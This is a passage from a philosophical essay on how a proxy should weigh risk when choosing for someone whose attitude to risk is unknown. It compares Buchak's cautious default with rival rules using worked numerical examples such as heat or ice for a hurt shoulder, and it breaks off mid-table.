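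Buchak's best answer comes from the distinction she draws between one person and many. A person is free to move utility between his own possible states, but others may not do it for him unless he chooses it. On this view, the claim of the worst-off self is like a debt that the creditor can cancel. The acquaintance can give up the claim because both of his possible selves will have made the same earlier decision, whereas the two patients have no decision in common. This makes the two halves of the rule consistent. But the rule then rests mainly on the person's authority over his own life rather than on fairness, and the answer doesn't explain why a proxy should assume that he has kept the claim if she has good evidence that most people would give it up.

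The future-selves argument also risks circularity, as Thoma mentions in a footnote. In 2017, Buchak used the cautious default as a premise to argue that worse-off people deserve priority. If she then defends the cautious default by saying that worse-off selves deserve priority, she assumes what the earlier argument was supposed to prove. A reader who already believes in priority for the worst off, and only wants to know how to choose for a stranger, can use the future-selves argument without this problem.

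In the abstract of her July 2026 lecture, Buchak (2026) still argues for "a tight connection" between making a risky choice for another person and distributing benefits and burdens across people. She derives her schema for taking risks for others from this connection. The schema covers both known and unknown risk attitudes, so she has to explain how a known attitude can override a fair division among someone's possible selves, the point Thoma questioned.

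The cautious default, applied behind the veil of ignorance, gives results about inequality that match many people's intuitions, and Buchak counts this as evidence for the default. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, challenges part of that evidence. He disputes the assumption that the choosers have an equal chance of being anyone in society, though not their cautious attitude. To calculate with that assumption, they would have to know how many people would end up in each social class under every set of principles they consider. He argues that they couldn't know this and that it would be wrong to let them use it in choosing a society's most basic principles.

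If Weithman is right, the Risk Principle loses some of the support it gets from its consequences for social justice, but this doesn't affect its use by a proxy choosing for one person. One of his premises is more relevant to proxies. He borrows from Rawls the idea that the right principle for regulating something depends on what kind of thing it is. If that is true, even a correct principle for distributing benefits among people may be wrong for distributing them across one person's possible futures.

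### Bad outcomes, losses and harms

The shoulder case may seem more convincing than it should because it combines several reasons to choose ice. The acquaintance is in moderate pain now, at 4. Heat can make him worse than he already is, and ice can't. If heat goes wrong, the proxy has caused him intense pain, and if ice goes wrong, she has only failed to relieve his pain. So three contrasts point the same way:

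- Worse against better states: a bad possible outcome counts for more than a good one that is equally likely.
- Losses against gains: a fall below some starting point counts for more than an equally large rise above it.
- Causing harm against failing to help: a proxy answers more for injuries she causes than for benefits she fails to provide.

Buchak's rule contains only the first of these contrasts. Risk-weighted expected utility has no starting point, so adding 5 to all four outcomes leaves the ranking of heat and ice unchanged. The starting point does matter for a proxy who is risk-neutral except that she counts every loss double. If she measures from the acquaintance's present condition, at 4, heat offers an even chance of gaining 6 or losing 4, which she values at −1, and ice offers an even chance of gaining nothing or 2, which she values at 1, so she picks ice. If she measures from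 intense pain, at 0, no outcome is a loss and she values both treatments at 5. If she measures from full relief, at 10, every outcome is a loss or no change and she values both at −10.

The choice of baseline isn't obvious, either. In *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, Jonker (2020) defines a negative outcome as one that is worse than a baseline, and says the baseline could be the status quo or the outcome that people want. If it is the outcome that people want, a missed gain is a loss. This can help a cautious proxy, because she only needs to show that the person is worse off in one case than in the other, not that losses are worse than missed gains.

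A different case with the same figures as the heat and ice case can separate causing harm from the rest. A woman in mild pain (6) is unconscious, and a surgeon offers her brother a preventive operation for her. Without it, she is equally likely to recover completely (10) or develop severe permanent pain (0). With it, she will be at 4 if she would have recovered anyway, and at 6 if she wouldn't have. A proxy at the five-to-one limit values the operation at 4.3 and waiting at 1.7, so her brother should consent.

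But if she would have recovered without it, the operation has given her a painful future instead of a healthy one, and she can complain that her brother agreed to it. That seems a far better complaint than a bold person could make about ice, even though the numbers are identical. Anyone who is comfortable with ice but uneasy about the operation is reacting partly to the difference between causing harm and failing to help, which is not part of the formula.

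Jonker gives an example that removes the other two contrasts. Someone has to break into a neighbour's house to save a person who is choking. He can either kick down the front door or use explosives, which carry a small chance of burning the house down. Jonker thinks the two acts aren't morally equivalent, even if the expected damage to the neighbour is the same. If the house burned down, the rescuer couldn't defend himself by saying that the options had seemed equally good, because the neighbour may care much more about the worst case than about the probable one. Both options harm the neighbour and leave him worse off than before, so the remaining difference is how bad the outcome could be.

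| Choice | Caution avoids the worst outcome | Only the gamble can leave the person worse off than now | Only the gamble can make the proxy a cause of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat or ice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explosives or kicking the door | Yes | No, both can | No, both can |
| Waiting or a preventive operation | Yes | No, both can | No, the operation can |

The break-in suggests that the contrast between worse and better states matters by itself. But it is an easier test than the shoulder case, because the possible mistakes differ so much in size. The neighbour might needlessly lose a door, or he might lose his house. When the two mistakes are equally large, as with the operation, the case for caution looks weaker without the other contrasts. A proxy who cares about causing harm needs a separate principle for it, and the two principles will sometimes support opposite choices.

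### When the safe option isn't good enough

The claim that nobody can complain about too much caution is least plausible when the cautious option is itself bad. Suppose that a life worth 10 is minimally decent, and a proxy must choose for someone whose life will otherwise be well below that level. One option gives her 4 for certain, and the other gives her a 30% chance of 12 and a 70% chance of 2. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so a risk-neutral proxy takes it. At the five-to-one limit it is worth only 2.4, so a proxy who follows the cautious default chooses the certain 4, which leaves her no chance of a minimally decent life.

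The cautious proxy would gamble only if the chance of success were above 54%, compared with 20% for a risk-neutral proxy. At a 30% chance, she would gamble only if the good outcome were worth about 47, almost four times the 12 assumed here. Someone might defend her by saying that a decent life is worth far more than 12, but she would still refuse the gamble unless its value were raised that far.

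Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that a proxy may sometimes choose a riskier option for someone even if it doesn't have the highest expected utility. She looks for a justification that the person could accept however the gamble turns out, and finds that this is easier to give when the proxy and the person are vulnerable and have only bad options. Thoma summarises a fuller version of the argument, in which the proxy may gamble if this gives the person a chance of rising above the minimally decent life that the person has a right to.

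That justification still holds if the gamble fails. If the woman in the example ends up at 2, the proxy can tell her that the safe option would certainly have left her without a decent life, and that this was the only way to try for one. If he plays safe and leaves her at 4, he has to say that he gave up her only chance of a decent life because she might have ended up 2 points worse off. "Not risky enough" is then a serious complaint. Hecht claims only that the proxy may take the risk. One could go further and say that if people have a right to a decent life, a proxy can owe them the chance of one. That would need another argument, since a duty to secure a decent life might not include a duty to gamble for it.

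Jonker thinks vulnerability is a reason for more caution. He writes about development projects, in which a company or aid agency with money and power makes decisions that matter far more to poor people than to itself. A drought or a failed harvest can trap them in chronic poverty. Ideally, they would take part in the decision. When that is impossible, their stated attitudes may be unreliable, because workers competing for jobs have reason to seem willing to accept danger, and communities competing for aid have reason to make their projects attractive. For such cases he proposes a "Vulnerability Veto", under which the decision-maker should reject the option that imposes more risk on vulnerable people if two options are otherwise equal.

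Hecht and Jonker disagree less than they seem to. Jonker's veto applies when other things are equal, and he allows a decision-maker to choose an option with a lower worst case if its expected effect is greater. The table varies the chance of reaching 12 and assumes that nothing else counts in favour of the gamble when applying Jonker's veto:

| Chance of 12 | Average value of the gamble | Hecht | Jonker | Cautious default |
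|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.5 | May gamble | Sure 4 | Sure 4 |
| 20% | 4 | May gamble | Sure 4 | Sure 4 |
| 30% | 5 | May gamble | May gamble | Sure 4 |
| 60% | 8 | May gamble | May gamble | Gamble |

At 30%, the cautious default is the only one of the three that forbids the gamble. Hecht and Jonker disagree at 20% and below, where the gamble is no better on average than the safe option. Even there, they don't disagree completely, because Jonker also lets a decision-maker accept a lower worst case if "there is some other reason in its favour". Hecht could say that the only chance of a decent life is such a reason.

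Which of them is right in a particular case probably depends on what the person can do next. A dying patient whose doctors offer an experimental drug gains little by waiting, so the possibility of a decent life matters most, as Hecht says. A farmer deciding whether to plant an untested seed can usually plant the old one this year and try the new one later, if a bad harvest doesn't ruin her first. If she stays at 4, she can still reach 10 later, but if she falls to 2, she may not be able to. Her proxy should therefore be cautious, for Jonker's reason, even if she is quite bold about risk. A person's vulnerability gives a proxy no reason to favour risk or caution until the proxy knows which of these situations the person is in.

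Buchak could accommodate the patient by calling it unreasonable to refuse a 30% chance of a decent life for the sake of 2 points, even if someone who already has a decent life could reasonably be that cautious. The most risk-averse reasonable attitude would then depend on how well off the person already is and what she could gain, much as *Pure Risk* allows individual attitudes to vary with the stakes. This would give a better answer in Hecht's case, but a single function such as r(p) = p^2.585 could no longer serve as the default for everyone.

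## What other rules could a proxy follow when the attitude is unknown?

A proxy who finds the cautious default too strict could instead use her own attitude to risk, choose the option with the best average outcome, adopt a typical person's attitude, or estimate how much risk this particular person would accept.

A small change to the shoulder case shows where these rules part. Suppose the proxy now thinks a spasm is more likely than a pulled muscle, at 60% to 40%. The utilities stay the same: heat gives the acquaintance 10 for a spasm and 0 for a pulled muscle, and ice gives him 4 and 6. Heat has the better average, 6 against 4.8, but whether he would choose it depends on his risk function:

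| Attitude | Heat | Ice | Choice | Cost to him of getting the other treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = √p | 7.7 | 5.3 | Heat | 2.5 |
| Risk-neutral | 6.0 | 4.8 | Heat | 1.2 |
| Mildly averse, r(p) = p^1.3 | 5.1 | 4.6 | Heat | 0.5 |
| r(p) = p² | 3.6 | 4.3 | Ice | 0.7 |
| Five-to-one, r(p) = p^2.585 | 2.7 | 4.2 | Ice | 1.5 |

A treatment's value is the certain outcome that a person with that attitude would consider equally good, so the rows share a scale. People switch from heat to ice when the exponent passes about 1.6. A proxy following the cautious default therefore chooses ice, although risk-neutral and mildly risk-averse people would both choose heat.

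### Any reasonable attitude, including the proxy's own

The most relaxed rule lets the proxy use any reasonable attitude she likes. Its best defence relies on an idea in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*. If attitudes to risk are just different sensible ways of pursuing one's ends, then a proxy who accepts the acquaintance's own view of how bad each outcome is, and applies any reasonable attitude to it, is still pursuing the acquaintance's good. Thoma also notes that experiments find no consistent practice when people choose for others, so under any other rule people would regularly fail in their duties.

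The drawback is that his treatment then depends on who happens to be with him when he hurts his shoulder. A bold friend applies heat and a cautious one applies ice, even though they agree about the odds and about him. This matters less if he chose his proxy. A man who names his sister rather than his brother to make his medical decisions may do so partly because he knows how each of them handles risk.

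Luc Bovens gives proxies some of this freedom, but only to be more cautious. In *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects* (2014), he imagines a planner who knows what risks people would accept if they were rational and fully informed, and argues that she may still choose more cautiously for them. Someone who gambles for himself and loses can take responsibility for the loss. Good people find a loss harder to shake off when they gambled for somebody else, so the planner can say that she won't have such a thing "happen on my watch". Bovens thinks a planner who follows people's own attitudes does nothing wrong either.

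Bovens gives a later example about childbirth in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*. He discusses a finding by Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi that mothers who are doctors have fewer unscheduled caesareans than other mothers. He models a woman for whom a vaginal birth offers a 2/3 chance of the best outcome, worth 1, and a 1/3 chance of the worst, worth 0. A caesarean is certain to give her slightly less than 2/3, so if fully informed, she would only just decline it. The obstetrician carries out the wishes of a patient who is a doctor and waits, but for other patients he makes the decision himself and operates a little sooner than they would have wanted.

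The example works better as an illustration than as evidence. Bovens points out that the difference disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary, which suggests that fees explain more of it than conscience does. He adds that Buchak's rule could also explain the difference, because an obstetrician probably has a better idea of another doctor's attitude to risk and chooses cautiously for everyone else.

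Bovens's view therefore doesn't support applying heat to a stranger. If the proxy knows the principal's attitude, Buchak requires her to defer to it, while Bovens lets her be more cautious. If she doesn't know it, both think she should err towards caution.

Thoma asks why only a cautious proxy should have this freedom. If a proxy may choose the attitude because she has to answer for the result, a bold proxy should be just as free to choose. Someone choosing for a person in desperate circumstances might be unable to live with having denied him his only chance of a decent life. Bovens could reply that people usually feel worse about a loss they caused than about a gain they passed up, but proxies' feelings vary. A friend who watches the acquaintance ache for a week, knowing that heat would have cured him, may feel just as bad. Thoma also notes that such feelings are naturally counted as part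 of the outcomes, and a proxy who counts them there is choosing partly for her own sake.

### The best average outcome

A risk-neutral proxy applies heat. She doesn't need to know people's attitudes to risk, and she weighs a missed gain the same as an equally large loss, so a bold principal can't accuse her of listening only to cautious ones. Some philosophers also defend risk neutrality by arguing that each choice is one of a long series.

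Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve defend a neutral rule for single choices with an example that Bovens retells. Parents must choose between living in a town and living in the country before they know whether their child will be disabled, which has a 50% chance. A disabled child's life would be worth 0.1 in the town and 0 in the country, while a healthy child's would be worth 0.8 in the town and 1 in the country. The country has the higher average value, 0.5 compared with 0.45. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the parents should move there because a rational and well-informed child would choose it for himself and nobody else has a competing claim.

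They change their answer if there are two children and exactly one of them will be disabled. That child could object that his parents had put his healthy sibling's larger benefit ahead of his own smaller one, so the parents should choose the town. Bovens doubts that the second child makes so much difference, because two siblings who both turned out to be disabled could complain too, saying that their parents should have given more weight to the possibility of a bad outcome. Derek Parfit would choose the town in every version, because he thinks a person's interests matter more when that person is badly off, whether or not anyone else is better off.

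But the case for the country supports a neutral default less than it seems to. Bovens describes Otsuka and Voorhoeve as using utilities that already reflect attitudes to risk. By definition, an ideally rational and informed child would consider a certain 0.5 as good as an even chance of 0 or 1. Parents who go by the average are therefore deferring to the choice an idealised version of their child would make.

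The utilities in the shoulder case measure only how good each outcome is. If the child's utilities also measured only that, his attitude to risk would still be unknown, and he would choose the town if he gave the better half of the possibilities less than a third of the weight. At the five-to-one limit, the town is worth 0.22 to him and the country 0.17. The example supports neutrality about value only for someone who already thinks that ideally rational people are neutral about it. A proxy who thinks that several attitudes are rational needs another reason to prefer the one in the middle.

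### The average or median person

A proxy might base her rule on the attitudes that people actually have. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* summarises a proposal of this kind that Tobey Scharding has made for public risks. Scharding works in the contractualist tradition, whose central idea is that the rules people live by must be justifiable to each of them. That is difficult when people differ in how much risk they will accept, because a limit on an industrial chemical that suits one person will seem lax to another. Scharding thinks honouring everyone's attitude would be unworkable, and holds that a public risk is justifiable if and only if it would be acceptable under the average attitude in the population.

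A city has to combine its residents' attitudes because it sets one limit for everybody, whereas a proxy for one person only lacks information about his attitude. She would use the average attitude as a substitute for what she would have learned by asking him. A contractualist would find this substitute awkward, because a person more cautious than average can still say that he would have rejected the risk, and under Buchak's test that complaint is decisive.

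Buchak mentions the typical attitude and the median attitude, though as possible assumptions about people choosing a society from behind the veil of ignorance. She observes that either would give extra weight to the very best off as well as the very worst off, because people tend to give too much weight to small chances of both good and bad outcomes. A proxy who copied them would take long shots on a friend's behalf as well as insure against unlikely losses. If the median person gives a 1% chance a weight of 5%, the proxy should be willing to give up as much as 5 units of her friend's utility for a 1% chance of winning 100. Most friends would not want this, including many who buy lottery tickets for themselves.

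The average and the median can also disagree, though both lead to heat in this example. Suppose that 80% of people are mildly averse, with r(p) = p^1.3, and the other 20% are at the five-to-one limit. The median person is mildly averse, so a proxy who uses the median attitude applies heat. A proxy who uses the average attitude takes the mean of everyone's weights for each probability. A treatment's value is a sum of steps multiplied by those weights, so its value on the average risk function is the average of the values that people would give it. Heat is then worth 4.65 and ice 4.52, so she applies heat too.

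If only 70% of people were mildly averse, the median proxy would still apply heat, but the average would favour ice, by 4.48 to 4.40. The mildly averse gain only 0.5 from getting the treatment they prefer, while the most cautious lose 1.5 from getting the one they don't. The average seems the better rule for a proxy because, unlike the median, it takes the size of these stakes into account. It favours heat only if at least about 74% of people are mildly averse.

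### A best guess about this person

Buchak thinks a proxy who learns that 80% of people would choose heat should still use ice, as long as a sizeable minority would refuse heat. Her formal rule is stricter, because it requires the most risk-averse reasonable attitude however rare it is. If one person in a thousand were at the five-to-one limit and everyone else were mildly averse, the proxy would still have to use ice.

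The main alternative is to estimate the patient's attitude, like any other unknown fact about him. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes deference as requiring a proxy to follow the patient's attitude if she knows it, and otherwise her best guess after taking reasonable steps to find out. The reasoning is that a proxy who cares what the patient would want should still care when she is unsure what that is.

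A best guess can mean the single most likely attitude, in which case any evidence that he is probably mildly averse favours heat. It can also mean weighting every attitude he might have by its probability. For a stranger, this gives the same result as the average rule, but it can also use evidence about the individual. If he climbs mountains and put his savings into a friend's restaurant, the proxy might raise the probability she gives to his being mildly averse from 80% to 95%. Heat would then be worth 5.0 and ice 4.6.

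Under the Risk Principle, evidence about a person's attitude to risk makes no difference until it amounts to knowledge. A proxy who is 95% confident that he is a risk-taker must still treat him as having the most cautious reasonable attitude, but a little more evidence could allow her to treat him as a risk-taker. A rule that weighs the possible attitudes avoids this sudden change.

One problem with guessing is that much of a proxy's evidence about a stranger concerns groups the stranger belongs to. If surveys showed that young men accept more risk than older women, a guessing proxy might apply heat to a young man and ice to an older woman with the same injury and the same odds. Each could object to being judged by age and sex. The cautious default avoids this objection by giving both the same treatment.

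The proxy needs to estimate which choice the person would want her to make, and how he chooses for himself is only indirect evidence of that. Thoma points out that a cautious person might welcome, or at least tolerate, a more daring agent. Conversely, a man who takes risks with his own shoulder may not want an acquaintance to take them for him.

### When neither gamble is better for the person

Guessing the person's attitude assumes that there is a right answer about which gamble is better for him. Jacob Nebel and Buchak proposed a different view in an unpublished 2021 handout, which Thoma reports in a footnote. On their view, one gamble is better for the person than another if all reasonable attitudes rank it higher. If reasonable attitudes disagree, it is indeterminate which gamble is better for him, whatever his own attitude is.

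If reasonable attitudes run from r(p) = √p to the five-to-one function, ice is better for the acquaintance when the chance of a spasm is below 32%, and heat is better when it is above 71%. At 60%, neither is better for him, nor are they equally good. Learning that he is mildly averse wouldn't change this. The proxy would then know what he would choose, but not which treatment serves his interests.

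The proxy could conclude that she may choose either treatment. But if she decides each case this way, she might apply heat when the chance of a spasm is 40% and ice when it is 60%, a pattern that no reasonable attitude would produce. She can avoid this by sticking to one attitude, though the indeterminacy view gives her no reason to choose a cautious one.

Alternatively, she could decide on grounds other than his interests. She could still follow the best-guess rule, as a way of respecting what he would probably want, or the cautious default, as a way of choosing something he couldn't reasonably object to. But a proxy who accepts the indeterminacy view can't defend ice by saying that it is better for him. She has to explain why she owes him a choice that meets the most cautious person's standard when heat would have been no worse for him.

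### Why not treat attitudes to risk like tastes?

Buchak would let a majority's taste decide which ice cream to buy. She treats risk differently because, she says, no reasonable taste takes priority over another, whereas caution is the default among reasonable attitudes to risk. That restates the difference she needs to explain, but her view provides a basis for two better answers.

One argument against relying on how common each attitude is uses the indeterminacy view. When a proxy guesses that the acquaintance likes chocolate, she is trying to get right a fact about which flavour is better for him. But if his attitude to risk doesn't affect which treatment is better for him, knowing how common each attitude is can't help her find the better treatment, and she needs some other basis for the decision.

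This answer works only if attitudes to risk are ways of pursuing ends, as Buchak thinks, and not part of what a person cares about, as Stefánsson and Bradley think. Thoma illustrates the difference with a patient whose proxy gambles against her wishes and wins. She gets everything she wants if her attitude is only a way of pursuing her ends, but if she also cares about the chances themselves, the proxy deprives her of something she values. On Stefánsson and Bradley's view, an attitude to risk is much like a taste, and the reason for refusing to guess at it no longer applies.

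The other answer is based on permission, since Buchak lets a proxy depart from the default distribution only if the principal wants her to. Most people's permission doesn't count as his. If 80% of people would lend a stranger their bicycle, that doesn't entitle anyone to take one from the street. The analogy works if applying heat is like taking the bicycle and applying ice is like leaving it alone. But the principal hasn't agreed to ice either, so applying ice counts as leaving him alone only if the cautious distribution is already the default, and the proxy was looking for a reason to believe that it is.

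A proxy can be cautious about the attitude of the person she is choosing for without ignoring the 80%. Of all the reasonable attitudes, the most risk-averse gives every gamble its lowest value, so a proxy who always adopts it is applying maximin to her uncertainty about attitudes. She considers only the possibility that he has that attitude. Buchak rejects maximin about outcomes, and it is hard to see why a proxy should accept it about attitudes.

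She could instead use the five-to-one function twice. In the population above, heat offers an 80% chance of something worth 5.1 to the acquaintance and a 20% chance of something worth 2.7. Ice offers an 80% chance of 4.6 and a 20% chance of 4.2. The five-to-one function gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.56, so heat is worth 4.1 and ice 4.4, and she still chooses ice. She would switch to heat if more than about 89% of people were mildly averse. If she had no idea which attitude was more common and treated them as equally likely, she would choose ice by a wide margin.

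This version treats attitudes and tastes alike, since the proxy could use the same function for a guest's unknown taste in food. It also explains why an 80% majority might not be enough, while leaving open that a larger one could be. Its main drawback is that the proxy must estimate how common different attitudes are, which the strict default doesn't require.

The table compares these rules with the strict default. For rules that depend on the population, the last column assumes that 80% of people are mildly risk-averse and 20% are at the five-to-one limit.

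| Rule | What the proxy needs to know, besides odds and values | Whom it disappoints | Chance of a spasm at which it agrees with the cautious default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious default | The limit of reasonable caution | Anyone much less cautious than the limit | – |
| Any reasonable attitude | Whether her own attitude is reasonable | Anyone whose attitude differs from hers | Always allows the cautious choice, never requires it between 32% and 71% |
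| Risk neutrality | Nothing | Cautious people most, bold people somewhat | Below 50% or above 71% |
| Median attitude | Which attitude is in the middle | Minorities, however much they have at stake | Below 56% or above 71% |
| Average attitude | How common each attitude is | People far from the average | Below 59% or above 71% |
| Weighted best guess | The same, plus evidence about this person | People who don't fit the evidence | As for the average, until she learns more about him |
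| Caution about outcomes and attitudes | How common each attitude is, and the limit of reasonable caution | Bold people, unless they are very common | Below 63% or above 71% |

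## Is a cautious default paternalistic, and what counts as knowing someone's attitude?

Suppose the acquaintance with the hurt shoulder is a bold man with a muscle spasm. He would have chosen heat, but the proxy didn't know that and gave him ice. He may mind the pain less than being treated as far more timid than he is. People call a choice paternalistic when someone makes it for another person's good without regard for that person's own judgment. Buchak's Risk Principle forbids proxies to impose their own attitudes to risk. A proxy who follows the cautious default doesn't impose her own, but she still imposes an attitude that Buchak thinks is far more cautious than most people's.

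### Overriding a will that nobody knows

Mogensen uses paternalism to explain why a proxy should defer to someone's attitude to risk when she knows it. He draws on Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), which holds that a person acts paternalistically if she acts for someone's sake but doesn't treat his will as authoritative in deciding what to do for him. On this account, a proxy acts paternalistically if she knows that her friend would accept a gamble but turns it down for him because she wouldn't accept it herself.

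Many philosophers add that a paternalist must think the other person is bad at looking after himself. The proxy may not think so, since she can accept that her friend's attitude is as reasonable as hers. Mogensen concedes that this may be a reason not to call her paternalistic, but he thinks the core of the wrong remains and is even harder to justify when she doesn't claim to know better.

The cautious default is a different case, because a proxy can't treat a will as authoritative if she doesn't know what it is. If the acquaintance is unconscious and never talked about risk, his will can't settle the choice, whichever rule she follows. Groll distinguishes a will that is structurally decisive, which settles a question simply because it is the person's will, from one that is substantively decisive, which only outweighs other considerations about his good. A proxy who infers from the man's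 mountain climbing that he would choose heat gives his probable will a lot of weight, but she isn't obeying it. On a strict reading of Groll, she is as open to the charge of paternalism as a cautious proxy.

*Internal and External Paternalism* defines a paternalist as someone who limits a person's liberty or interferes with his decision-making for his own good, and does so against his will, without his consent, or with indifference to his values, preferences or desires. The definition doesn't strictly apply to a proxy choosing for an unconscious man, because he is making no decision for her to interfere with. But its mention of indifference helps explain what is troubling about the cautious default. If the proxy has good evidence that he takes risks, and ignores it because it falls short of knowledge, she is indifferent to what he probably wants. A proxy with no evidence of his attitude to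 risk isn't indifferent in this way.

Her reason for being cautious matters too. If she chooses ice because she thinks caution is good for people, she replaces his view of his own good with hers. If she chooses it because she won't expose him to a risk he hasn't accepted, she is restricting herself, not correcting him. Buchak gives this second reason. It works less well when the cautious option is intrusive, as when a brother consents to a preventive operation on his unconscious sister.

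*What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes* (2023) describes a model of complaints by the philosopher Pietro Cibinel that is more favorable to the bold man. On this model, he has a legitimate complaint if he would have chosen differently and would have been better off as a result, and the more he missed out on, the stronger his complaint. A bold man who gets ice for a spasm therefore has as strong a complaint as a cautious man who gets heat for a pulled muscle, whereas Buchak accepts only the cautious man's. But if the bold man turns out to have a pulled muscle, he has no complaint under the model, since ice was better for him. Anyone who thinks overriding a person's judgment is wrong in itself will find that too lenient.

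### When the proxy could have asked

If the acquaintance can talk, his attitude is unknown only because nobody has asked him. The Risk Principle, as Buchak words it, applies the default whenever the proxy doesn't know his attitude, and it doesn't require her to find out. A proxy who likes to play safe could therefore avoid asking him and still follow the principle, while treating him in exactly the way that critics call paternalistic.

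The deferential rule in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* doesn't have this gap, because it lets a proxy guess only after she has taken "reasonable steps" to learn the person's attitude. The cautious default needs the same condition even more. The brother, for example, must choose between a certain loss of 4 years of his sister's life and a 10% chance that she loses 18. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she is risk-neutral and a 20% chance that she is at the five-to-one limit of reasonable caution. Under the default he accepts the certain loss, which is 2.2 years worse than the gamble by her own attitude if she is risk-neutral. Asking her would save her about 1.8 years on average, so he should wait for her to wake up even if the delay shortens her life by a year. If he followed the average attitude instead, he would gamble, and asking would save her only about three weeks on average.

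In this case, the more cautious the default, the more a proxy has to do before she may use it. She should ask the person about the choice itself, and if he answers, she does not need to work out his attitude to risk.

### From a patient's values to her attitude to risk

Most doctors accept that they should defer to a patient's view of how good or bad each outcome would be. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that, for the same reasons, they should also defer to the patient's attitude to risk. In his example, a doctor can't tell which of two invented diseases a patient has, the mostly harmless "examplitis" or the disabling "caseopathy". A treatment cures only caseopathy and has unpleasant side effects in everyone. Withholding it could lead to the best outcome or the worst, while giving it leads to something in between, so the cautious choice is to treat.

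One of his arguments is about autonomy. When a patient isn't making a decision herself, a doctor can respect her autonomy by trying to make the one she would have made. Her attitude to risk would have affected that decision, so a doctor who adopts her values but uses his own attitude to risk may choose something she would have refused.

The other argument is about welfare. Some philosophers think a person's well-being consists in getting what she prefers, and others think her preferences are only good evidence of what will benefit her. Makins thinks a patient's preference for a less risky treatment matters on either view, because it either makes that treatment good for her or is good evidence that it is.

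The evidence version seems weaker for risks than for outcomes. A pianist knows better than her surgeon how bad a stiff finger would be for her, because it would affect her life. She has no similar inside knowledge of how much weight a 10% chance should have. The autonomy argument doesn't depend on her knowing best, so it extends to risk more easily.

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published eleven short commentaries alongside the paper. In one of them, *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms*, Sarela (2023) questions whether doctors often make such choices at all. Sarela notes that the law and professional rules require doctors to involve patients in decisions, so the question is which treatments a doctor should offer. The problem remains, because a doctor who leaves a risky treatment off the list in case the patient is cautious has overridden the will of someone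 he could have consulted, and the patient may never find out.

### The attitude someone wishes she had

Makins thinks doctors should follow the attitude to risk that a patient endorses on reflection, or "what they want themselves to want", which may differ from the attitude behind the patient's usual choices. He calls this a higher-order attitude, meaning an attitude towards one's own attitudes. He imagines someone who always makes cautious choices about his health and dislikes this about himself, because he never takes the risks that some benefits require. Another person habitually gambles, in healthcare and elsewhere, and wishes he didn't. Makins thinks it would be a serious mistake to defer to either habit. Similarly, a smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette but doesn't want to want it, and many philosophers think that both her autonomy and her good depend on the second desire.

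Suppose the certain loss in the medical case is 3 years, and the sister has the risk function r(p) = p² but wishes she were risk-neutral. She would take the certain loss for herself, but under Makins's rule her brother should gamble. If the gamble fails, she loses 18 years because of a risk she would have refused if awake.

Kelley (2023), in *Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy*, raises what seems to be the most damaging objection. She separates people who endorse their risk attitude from people who wish they had a different one. She accepts that respect for autonomy and concern for welfare may support deferring to the first group's attitudes, but finds this less clear for the second.

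Her doubt is reasonable. A shy woman may wish she were the kind of person who sings in public without wanting a friend to push her onto the stage. She wants to become braver, and nobody can do that for her, especially while she is unconscious. Such a wish, like the choices she makes for herself, is only indirect evidence of how she wants a proxy to choose. An instruction such as "don't be as timid for me as I am for myself" is much better evidence. The gambler's wish is a better guide to how he wants others to act, because someone who wants to stop gambling usually does want his friends to keep him away from the table.

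Ryan and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Reconsidering risk attitudes*, object that doctors can't easily find out or verify higher-order attitudes, and that a patient could also have third- or fourth-order attitudes. They also argue that Makins's view is more paternalistic than it looks, because it counts a preference as autonomous only on the limited occasions when someone has reflected on his own attitude to risk. The regress is a small problem for a proxy, since she can stop where the person stopped reflecting. The charge of paternalism is more serious, especially when the view is combined with the Risk Principle. If only endorsed attitudes count, a man who never thought about the matter has no attitude for a proxy to know, and his wife would have to use the cautious default even if she had watched him take risks for thirty years.

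She can avoid this if his actual attitude counts unless he disowns it, which is all that Makins's two examples require. But in *Defending deference* (2023), his reply to the commentaries, Makins says that if autonomy or well-being is tied too closely to people's actual preferences, some of those preferences will seem obviously bad for them.

### Ends or means

Makins extends the case for deference from values to attitudes to risk by assuming that the two are enough alike. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* argues that the case for deference depends on what kind of attitude an attitude to risk is. If Stefánsson and Bradley are right that people care about chances themselves, any reason a proxy has to defer to a patient's attitude to a scar is also a reason to defer to the patient's attitude to chances.

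If Buchak is right that attitudes to risk are only ways of pursuing ends, concern for welfare gives a proxy no reason to defer to the patient's attitude. Respect for the patient could still be a reason, but respect doesn't require deferring to every way someone pursues an end. Thoma imagines a shopper who always picks the left-hand one of two equally good lettuces. Someone shopping for her would have no reason to copy the habit. Makins similarly notes that nobody expects doctors to agonise over decisions or write lists of pros and cons because their patients do.

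An attitude to risk seems to matter more than a mere habit. Thoma suggests that it may be a character trait that is important to someone's identity. She also discusses Murray and Buchak's proposal that it is more like a resolution, since the person has decided how to weigh good chances against bad ones. But it isn't clear that other people have to act on someone's resolutions. For example, a woman's resolution to run every morning gives only her a reason to run.

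Makins replies that even if attitudes to risk aren't desires, people can have desires about them, and doctors should follow those desires. This only helps patients who have them. He also doubts Buchak's view, at least in medicine. Weiss Goitiandia reports in *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients?* that Makins thinks medical options are so concrete that a patient's preferences among risky ones must have something to do with what she wants.

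A more secure basis for deference is that the decision belongs to the principal. Thoma remarks that the duty to defer may be stronger when a proxy makes a choice that would ordinarily be the principal's own than when an official makes a decision that was never up to the person affected. If the shopper asks a friend to bring her the left-hand lettuce, he has a reason to pick it, even though her habit gave him none. On this view, what a principal has said about how to choose for him binds his proxy directly, while what the proxy has observed about him is evidence of what he would have said.

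### What counts as knowing

The usual way of learning someone's attitude is to ask people who know him. In *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes*, an unconscious patient arrives at a hospital with one of two ailments:

| | First ailment (25%) | Second ailment (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 10 | 7 |
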